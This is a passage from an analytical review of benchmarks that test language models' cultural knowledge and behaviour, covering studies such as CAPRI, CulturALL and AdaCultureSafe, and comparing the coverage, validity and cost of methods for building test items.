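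Defenders can also argue that knowledge is necessary for good behaviour, even if it isn't sufficient. This is convincing when the right response depends on a particular fact, such as the taboo on giving clocks in Taiwan. But a model can respond politely about a funeral custom that was absent from its training data, so general politeness may be enough for some kinds of behaviour.

### Knowing where a user is from and ignoring it

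*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests whether models give measurements in the units a user is used to, a behaviour that does require knowing a particular fact.

Their dataset, CAPRI, contains 4,992 conversations in English between a user and a chatbot about an image. In 3,672 of them, the user's last question is about a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price. Each conversation has versions for up to ten countries, which differ only in the clues about where the user is from. In one conversation, a customer asks for help with a thermometer that shows both Fahrenheit and Celsius. The chatbot asks for a name and phone number, and the customer gives either the name James and an American number or the name Antoine and a French one. James should get an answer in Fahrenheit and Antoine in Celsius. Answers are scored only on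 the unit, so a model can misread the thermometer and still be marked right.

Miao and colleagues varied the strength of the clues to the user's country. The weakest version has only the final question, and another has a conversation with no clues. Other versions stop the conversation after one or two clues, or let it continue to its natural end. In the most explicit version, the user says "I am from France".

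To check that the clues worked, the researchers asked people who had lived in the relevant country to take the chatbot's role. These people chose the right unit 91% of the time, and 75% of the time in some American conversations included as a control. The figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded annotators who got most of their answers wrong.

Each model named the user's country and answered the user's question as two separate tasks. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and several open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

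With no clues, the best model in each family could almost never name the country, and it chose the right unit about 30% to 60% of the time. One clue raised accuracy on the country to around 80%, and two made it almost perfect. Accuracy on the unit rose much more slowly and stayed well below accuracy on the country. The instructions had told the models to suit the answer to the user's cultural background, so a missing instruction doesn't explain their errors.

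The scores on units are even less impressive than they look, because a model could get most answers right without adapting to the user. Nine of the ten countries mainly use metric units for the measurements tested. Based on the dataset's counts, a program that ignored the conversation and always answered in metric units and US dollars would be right about 74% of the time.

The models did much better when Miao and colleagues told them to work out the user's background first and then answer. Accuracy on the unit then matched or exceeded accuracy on the country. Letting the models reason without this instruction also helped, but less. Smaller models still had a gap even with the instruction. In the smallest Gemma model, only 3% of the written reasoning explicitly connected the user's country to the unit, compared with 93% in the largest. (A program searched for particular wordings, so it missed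 some connections.)

This is good evidence that the larger models had the necessary knowledge and didn't use it. The evidence is less clear for Llama, which did poorly on units even when users stated their country. Miao and colleagues didn't separately ask which units each country uses, so Llama may have lacked that knowledge. The tests also used a light version of Gemini and fairly small open models. Today's strongest models, which often reason before they answer, would probably do better.

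The gap also depends on the language of the conversation. When the researchers translated a set of conversations about prices into French, Korean and Portuguese, the gap shrank considerably for Qwen-32B, though the model still gave some prices in dollars. The problem is therefore likely to be worst for people who write to a chatbot in English but live somewhere that doesn't use dollars or Fahrenheit.

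CAPRI also has 1,320 conversations about questions with no correct answer, such as whether six o'clock is "afternoon" or "evening". Gemini's answers changed as clues were added, but often in the same way regardless of culture. In one set of clock images, a single clue changed its answer from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries.

### Open writing and realistic tasks

In *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, Bhatt and Diaz (2024) distinguish between testing knowledge on its own (intrinsic evaluation) and testing how a model uses it in a realistic task (extrinsic evaluation). They had models write stories on 35 topics and answer open questions on 345 more, with a nationality in each prompt. They first asked whether the texts varied with the nationality.

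Some variation is necessary because the same wedding story won't suit both Korea and Brazil. But a model could give the couple Korean names and leave the rest of an American wedding unchanged. Someone who knows Korean weddings has to read the story to judge whether a change is an improvement.

*CulturALL* keeps short answers but makes the questions more realistic. In one item, someone writing in Chinese wants to choose flowers in late August. The model must work out which festival is coming, recall its customs and the meanings of different flowers, and then recommend a flower. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored highest, at 44.5%. Without search it scored 37.9%, about the same as GPT-5's 37.6%.

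These scores are from 2025, and they are low partly by design. Annotators made easy items harder, for example by naming a less familiar hiking trail in Hong Kong instead of Hong Kong itself, and the builders removed any item that all 15 tested configurations answered correctly. A model may also answer wrongly because it misunderstood the language, lacked a fact or reasoned badly. The gain from web search suggests that missing facts explain some failures. The builders could identify failures to apply knowledge by asking about the festival and the flowers separately, then looking only at models that answer both correctly.

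Some scenarios may also be closer to a Chinese visitor's experience than to a local person's. The annotators for English, Japanese, Korean and Spanish were Chinese speakers who had studied those languages, and the builders drew material about other countries from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. Zhou and colleagues warn about this kind of outside view.

In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) collected 1,623 Arabic prompts on sensitive subjects, such as whether to share wedding photos online. Native speakers from five Arab countries rated six models' full replies from 1 (strongly inappropriate) to 5 (fully appropriate) and explained each rating.

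Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.84 and Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic speakers, 3.83. The reasons for their low ratings were very different:

| Reason given for a low rating | Gemini 3.1 | Fanar 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Secular or Western framing | 28% | 6% |
| Excessive neutrality | 18% | 6% |
| Scriptural or factual error | 6% | 29% |

A knowledge test might catch Fanar's misquoted verses, but it would miss most of what people disliked about Gemini. Instructions that gave the models no new facts also changed their scores on an automatic scale trained on the human ratings. Gemini's score rose from 3.92 to 4.57 when the researchers added an instruction to answer in line with Arab values. The score of Allam-7B, an Arabic model like Fanar, fell from 3.47 to 2.79 when they added an instruction to be helpful and objective.

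Here, "appropriate" means that a reply fits widely shared norms. The researchers deliberately chose subjects on which Arab and Western expectations differ, but people within the region also disagree. Each of the 50 most disputed replies received ratings of both 1 and 5. A higher score therefore isn't always better for the person who asked.

### The correlations that exist

None of these studies compares the same models' scores on a knowledge benchmark with their behaviour. Kang, Lin and colleagues (2026) come closest in *AdaCultureSafe*. They collected 4,800 descriptions of customs in 22 countries and had a model write ten questions about each. Five are multiple-choice and ask about the custom. The other five are meant to provoke a disrespectful answer, for example by inviting the model being tested to condemn ancestor worship in Vietnam. Two language models scored the replies for respect.

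Kang and colleagues then tested whether a model was more respectful about the customs it knew better. The correlation was close to zero. However, the averages for each country that they publish give a different picture:

| Model | Knowledge | Respect (out of 100) | Correlation across customs | Correlation across countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.6% | 55.6 | −0.05 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.7% | 54.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
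| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1% | 59.9 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

For Mistral and Qwen, the country correlation comes mostly from the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which score high on both measures. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.15 for Mistral and 0.2 for Qwen. The models' training data may contain more sympathetic material about these countries, or the provocative questions about them may be milder.

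The near-zero correlations across customs are weaker evidence than they seem. Most knowledge scores are near the top of the scale, and a score based on five questions is imprecise, so even a real relationship would be hard to detect. A model may also not need the particular fact to behave appropriately here, since it can refuse to insult Vietnamese families without knowing how they honour their ancestors.

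Kang and colleagues also trained Llama to give respectful answers that draw on cultural knowledge. Its respect score rose by 12 points, while its knowledge score rose by only 0.2. So behaviour can improve a lot with almost no change in measured knowledge. The researchers attribute the improvement to the answers' use of cultural knowledge, but they trained the model only on Chinese customs, and its respect score rose by about as much for Mexico and Vietnam as for China. The model may mainly have learned to handle hostile questions about any culture better.

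All of these correlations are across customs or countries within one model, so they can't show whether a model that scores higher than another on BLEnD will also give better advice. No published study seems to have tested that directly.

### A study that could settle it

The study would need matching tasks for each custom. For the Taiwanese taboo on giving clocks, researchers could first ask the model which gifts people in Taiwan consider unlucky. In a separate conversation, they could ask it for an advertising campaign for a Taiwanese clock manufacturer, without mentioning gifts or taboos. A third task would check that the model doesn't apply the taboo too widely, for instance to a Taiwanese customer who collects clocks and wants one for his birthday. People from Taiwan would judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them or whether it had answered the factual question correctly.

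Suppose a model knows 800 of 1,000 customs and behaves appropriately in 480 (60%) of the matching tasks. For the 200 customs it doesn't know, it behaves appropriately in 40 tasks (20%). Appropriate behaviour would then be three times as likely when the model knows the custom, but the model would still behave inappropriately in 40% of those tasks. If the rate were 60% in both groups, the factual questions would not help predict which tasks the model gets right.

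Knowledge might still not cause the difference, since well-known customs may be easier to handle. Researchers could check by repeating the tasks with the relevant fact in the prompt. If the 20% rises to 60%, missing knowledge was probably the main problem for those customs. If the model still fails on many customs it already knew, it needs help applying facts, such as the two-step instruction that worked in CAPRI.

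Testing whether scores correlate across models requires many more models than most studies include. Altinisik and colleagues found a correlation of −0.58 between their scores and general safety scores, but it wasn't statistically significant because they tested six models. A correlation across six models has to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about 0.28 across 50 models.

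The researchers could control for general ability with the same kind of check as for BLEnD and CulturalBench, by testing whether scores on Indonesian facts predict behaviour in Indonesian tasks better than scores on Nigerian facts do.

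## Comparing coverage, validity and cost to choose a method

A study of how models apply 1,000 customs needs 1,000 sound questions. The method used to produce them largely determines which groups the test covers, how trustworthy the gold answers are, and what the work costs.

The table gives at least one example of each method, and two of these examples need some introduction. Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) cut more than 3,600 drafts to the 1,696 questions in *CulturalBench*. Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, combined three methods to build a collection called SCALE.

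| Method and example | Groups | Items | Who chose the questions | Checks | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web extraction: CANDLE | 386 countries, regions, religions and occupations | 60,000 clusters of statements, no test items | Writers on the web, within the builders' topics | Crowdworkers rated samples | Unknown |
| Model generation: Putri and colleagues | 2 languages | 2,246 | GPT-4 Turbo, from the researchers' concepts | Researchers reviewed 600 | Unknown |
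| Shared templates: BLEnD | 16 places | 52,557 from 500 templates | People from all 16 places | Five answers per question, one or two reviewers per place | Unknown |
| Templates filled in locally: *Macaron* | 20 countries | 1,977 | Builders chose the templates, local people the content | Three people answered every question | $9 per ten templates, total unknown |
| Human writing from set concepts: Putri and colleagues | 2 languages | 2,997 | Annotators, from the researchers' concepts | Reviewers, then five answers per question | Over $3,000 |
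| Human writing from experience: CulturalBench | 45 regions | 1,696 | The people who wrote them | Five local people per question | Unknown |
| Annotator and model together: Ziems and colleagues | 2 countries | 1,107 answers | Annotators and GPT-3.5 Turbo | None reported for these answers | $20 an hour plus bonuses, total unknown |
| Combined sources: SCALE | 29 countries | Names of dishes, festivals and so on, no test items | Wikidata's editors, Gemini 1.5 Pro and local contributors | Local people checked 30% of Gemini's items | Unknown |

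Only one row has a total, so we can't rank the methods by price from the known figures. Extraction costs money even though nobody has to write anything. Nguyen and colleagues needed two days on 6,000 processor cores just to prepare CANDLE's text, which would cost about $5,800 at two cents per core per hour. That is only half a cent for each of the 1.1 million sentences, but a builder would still have to turn them into questions and check them.

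### The cost of a usable item

The price of a draft is misleading if reviewers throw many drafts away. A more useful figure is

cost per usable item = (drafting cost + review cost) ÷ share of drafts that survive

where both costs are per draft. Putri and colleagues supply most of the numbers for an example, since they had people and GPT-4 Turbo write questions from the same concepts.

The 2,997 human-written questions cost over $3,000, or about $1 each. The total seems to cover writing, review and the 15,000 answers annotators gave to one another's questions. Nearly all of the 3,000 drafts survived because reviewers sent faulty ones back for correction, so dividing by the survival rate hardly changes the cost per question.

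The survival rate matters much more for the generated Sundanese items. In the sample of 300, 51% of the questions and 58.67% of the sets of options had no errors. The share of items with no errors in either part could be anywhere from about 10%, if the errors overlapped as little as possible (51 + 58.67 − 100), to 51%, if they overlapped as much as possible. If errors in questions and options were independent, the share would be about 30% (0.51 × 0.5867).

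The fee for generating a question is unknown but probably tiny, so most of the cost lies in the review. At 30% survival, generation beats the human price of $1 only if reviewing a draft costs less than 30 cents. At $20 an hour, that pays for 54 seconds in which to read a question and five options and decide whether they are right. The limit is about 17 seconds if 10% survive and 92 seconds if 51% do. (Reviewers on lower pay would have longer.)

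This overstates the waste, because many of the faulty items need only a small repair. Of the Sundanese questions, 16% had typos or similar slips and 18% had awkward phrasing. In 32% of the sets of options, the main problem was that some were in the wrong language. A fluent speaker can fix all of these. If reviewers discard only the 8% of questions with errors of context and the 8% of option sets with invalid options, about 84% of items survive, again assuming independence. Repairs take time too, so the formula needs another term:

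cost per usable item = (drafting cost + review cost + share repaired × cost of a repair) ÷ share that survives

If a review costs 20 cents and a repair 30 cents, excluding the model's fee, discarding every faulty item leaves 30% of the drafts usable and costs 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or about 67 cents per usable item. Repairing 54% of the drafts raises the usable share to 84% and lowers the cost to (0.20 + 0.54 × 0.30) ÷ 0.84, or about 43 cents per usable item.

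That is less than half the human price, but a question without errors can still be a poor one. If half of the error-free questions were as bland as the one about the main ingredient of crackers, and the builder dropped them, the cost per question would double to 86 cents, erasing most of the saving.

Projects that use human writers can also discard many drafts. Chiu and colleagues first removed drafts that weren't relevant to any region, then sent each of the remaining 3,000 or so to five people from the relevant region. They kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer. About 47% of the original drafts survived, and each published question required nearly nine judgments on average. At half a minute per judgment and $20 an hour, the checking alone would cost about $1.50 per published question. Some of the rejected questions were probably bad, but others may have concerned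 customs that vary within the country.

### What item counts hide

Builders tend to report large numbers of items, many of which ask about the same fact.

| Benchmark | Reported size | Distinct questions | Questions per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoMLAMA | 3,125 prompts | about 25 | about 25 |
| BLEnD | 52,557 items | 500 | up to 500 |
| CulturalBench, Hard version | 6,784 true/false judgments | 1,696 | about 38 on average |

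BLEnD's total counts each short-answer question twice for 14 of the 16 places, once in English and once in the local language. It also counts each multiple-choice question once for every set of distractors. There are at most 8,000 combinations of question and place, so the average combination appears more than six times. The repeats are useful, for example for separating knowledge of a country from skill in its language, but they don't cover any more customs.

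A builder can also measure how evenly the items are spread over topics. If *p* is each topic's share of the items, then

effective number of topics = 1 ÷ Σ *p*²

With six topics, the effective number of topics is 6 if all have equal shares, and it approaches 1 as a single topic dominates. BLEnD's 500 short-answer questions have 5.8 effective topics. Its multiple-choice items have 4.3 for the United States but only 2.6 for Iran, where more than half of the items are about holidays.

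*Macaron* measures coverage by tagging its questions with 22 aspects of culture and counting the questions under each. These totals are good for spotting neglected topics, but they add up to more than the number of questions because one question can have several tags.

The number of countries is misleading in a different way, because it doesn't show whose customs within each country the answers describe. CulturalBench's requirement of four votes out of five sounds strict. But suppose that 70% of a country follows one custom and 30% follows another. A random panel of five will give the majority's custom at least four votes 53% of the time, and the minority's answer may then count as wrong. (The panel could select several answers, which helps if people know about customs other than their own.)

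This problem is larger for some topics than others. In the Indian study by Madhusudan and colleagues, all five regions agreed on 23% of the questions about traffic and transport but only 2% of those about festivals and rituals. A single answer for India is therefore much safer for transport questions than for festival questions. Asked about games at harvest festivals, people in the south named *jallikattu*, a bull-taming sport, while people in central India named kite flying.

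Models may also treat some regions as the norm. Madhusudan and colleagues tested eight models on 79 multiple-choice questions that didn't name a region. The models chose answers from central and northern India 30–40% more often than they would have without a preference. A benchmark with gold answers from those regions would count this preference as knowledge of India.

Even a careful team can be too small to reveal such differences. Of the six people who wrote Putri and colleagues' Indonesian questions, five lived on Java and one on Bali. The Balinese annotator's answers conflicted with the writers' answers most often. The researchers point out that, with only one person from Bali, this could be a regional difference or a personal one.

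It would be more informative to report the number of distinct questions for each group, how those questions are spread across topics, and the regions, religions and first languages of the people who supplied the answers.

### Combining three sources

SCALE is a list of named things, such as the kimono under Japanese clothing and *lavash*, a flatbread, under Armenian food. A benchmark builder could turn these entries into questions. Stepanyan and colleagues collected the entries in three stages, with the later stages meant to fill gaps left by the earlier ones.

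Data collection began with Wikidata, a public database. A program followed links such as "instance of" to find clothing, food, historical events, holidays, landmarks, sportspeople and sports teams. This took little enough work to cover 29 countries, but the coverage was uneven across topics. Landmarks and historical events are especially well documented and make up about 90% of the data collected, so the seven categories amount to at most 2.5 effective topics.

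Next, they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the Wikidata list for a country and category, such as German clothing or Mexican festivals, and asked for 30 items that weren't on it. They repeated this ten times, adding the new items to the list each time, which produced up to 300 more candidates for each pairing.

To save money, Stepanyan and colleagues ranked the candidates by their popularity in web searches and had people check only the bottom 30%, reasoning that obscure items were more likely to be mistakes or inventions. This should catch many invented dishes, but it's less likely to catch a real dish listed under the wrong country, since a famous dish ranks high whichever country the model assigns it to. They acknowledge that the other 70% may contain errors.

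Three local people checked each selected item, and one "yes" was enough to keep it. Suppose each person recognizes a real regional custom 30% of the time and wrongly accepts a false one 10% of the time. Accepting items on one vote would keep 66% of the real customs and 27% of the false ones. Requiring two votes would keep 22% of the real ones and 3% of the false ones. The lenient rule makes sense for a list of candidates, which is what SCALE provides, but a builder who wants gold answers would need another check.

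Finally, people in nine countries contributed clothing, food and holidays from their own knowledge, adding about 200 items per category that the earlier stages had missed. This is good evidence that a database and a model together leave gaps, even after the model is prompted ten times for more items.

Translators then adapted the entries. In English, for example, they kept "kimono" instead of replacing it with "dress". But SCALE has only one language per country, such as Hindi for India and English for Nigeria, so a test in Tamil or Hausa would need further work.

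Stepanyan and colleagues used the list to see which countries models mention without being asked about them. They asked vague questions, such as which dishes to recommend to a chef, and looked for SCALE's entries in the replies. Items from the United States appeared in 63% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and items from Indonesia in 6%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 53% and 7%. The experiment cost under $150, which covered running the models but not building the list.

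The contrast is probably real, but some individual results look odd. Gemini's answers about festivals scored zero for Spain, although one question asked for the world's most unique festivals and La Tomatina, the Spanish tomato fight, would be a likely answer. The list or the matching program may have missed something the model mentioned.

### A screening test for 100 countries

A screening test is meant to find the countries where a model does badly, so that someone can examine them more closely. The scores need to be comparable across countries, which favours shared templates. About 100 questions per country would be enough to distinguish a country at 80% from one at 40%, since a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. With five answers per question, one minute per answer and pay of $20 an hour, 100 countries would cost about $17,000, before translation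 and review.

BLEnD removes a question for every country if it doesn't suit one of them. The builder couldn't do this across 100 countries, because even if each question had a 2% chance of not suiting a given country, only 13% of the questions would remain. It would be better to skip a question only where it doesn't apply, and to compare two countries on the questions they share.

Finding 500 suitable people may be harder than paying them. *CultureVLM* (2025) used ten annotators, hired through a contractor, for its test of how well models understand images from over 100 countries. Two annotators labelled each item and another verified the result, and all were told to use search engines as well as their own experience. Ten people can't know over 100 countries first-hand, so much of the checking must have relied on what was already online.

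Extracted or generated answers are an acceptable substitute for a first screening where local people can't be found, as long as the builder reports those countries separately. When Nguyen and colleagues compared statements extracted by CANDLE with statements generated by GPT-3, raters found them about equally plausible but found CANDLE's more distinctive (0.89 against 0.73, out of 2). GPT-3 was also better at guessing countries from CANDLE's statements (75%) than from its own (58%). Newer models can probably write more specific statements, and GPT-3.5's were rated slightly above CANDLE's in the later MANGO study.

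If the test is multiple-choice, the builder should also check whether the options give away the answer. Chiu and colleagues had a program pick the option closest in meaning to the country's name, without using the question. It scored 40% on CulturalBench's Easy version, where random guessing gives 25%. This check costs almost nothing, even for 100 countries.

### A deployment test for one minority language

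A clinic in West Java that wants to offer patients a chatbot in Sundanese needs to know whether the chatbot gives suitable advice in that language. The best method is to have local speakers write realistic requests based on what patients ask, since the clinic doesn't need to compare West Java with Korea.

Such items cost more than quiz questions. If a request and its marking rubric take 15 minutes to write, 200 of them take 50 hours. Having five people each spend two minutes checking every request adds 33 hours. At $20 an hour, the total is about $1,700. If 80% of the requests pass the checks, each usable one costs about $10, or ten times as much as one of Putri and colleagues' questions.

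The clinic also has to pay for marking every time it tests a model. If two people each spend three minutes on every reply, marking 160 replies takes 16 hours and costs $320, which is affordable for a few models. A language model could do some of the marking later, once the clinic has compared that model's marks with those of local people.

It might be cheaper to have a model draft the requests and local speakers correct them, but the speakers should choose the topics. They should also differ in age, education and district, as the patients do. In Putri and colleagues' study, disagreements among the Sundanese annotators didn't vary significantly by region. This is mildly reassuring for a test limited to West Java, though there were only six annotators.

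### A test that must stay difficult

Some builders want a test that new models can't soon master, so they keep only the questions that a strong model gets wrong. As models improve, a smaller share of the drafts survives. If a sound draft costs $1 and the model answers 80% of the drafts correctly, each remaining question costs $5. The cost rises to $20 at 95% and $50 at 98%.

Mixed-initiative annotation has the most to offer here, since it aims to raise the share of material that models miss. In the study by Ziems and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 missed about 9% of the traditionally annotated answers and 15% of the jointly built ones for Indonesia, and 8% and 18% for Nigeria. A builder who cared only about finding gaps could therefore pay about 1.7 times as much for a jointly built answer in Indonesia, and more than twice as much in Nigeria, without paying more for each gap found. We can't tell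 whether the method stays within those limits without knowing how many hours each kind of answer took. The two sets also covered different topics, so another team might not find the same advantage.

Selecting difficult questions also tends to select ones with mistakes, so other members of the group need to confirm that each remaining answer is right and that the custom matters to them. If five people spend half a minute each, this costs about 83 cents per question. When a difficult question already costs $20 to find, there is little reason to skip the check.

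The builder would then have to keep the questions private and regularly write new ones against current models, preferably from several companies. A fixed set of private questions that nobody selected for difficulty would also help. Without one, if the best score stays at 40% for three years, users can't tell whether models have stopped improving or the questions have become harder.
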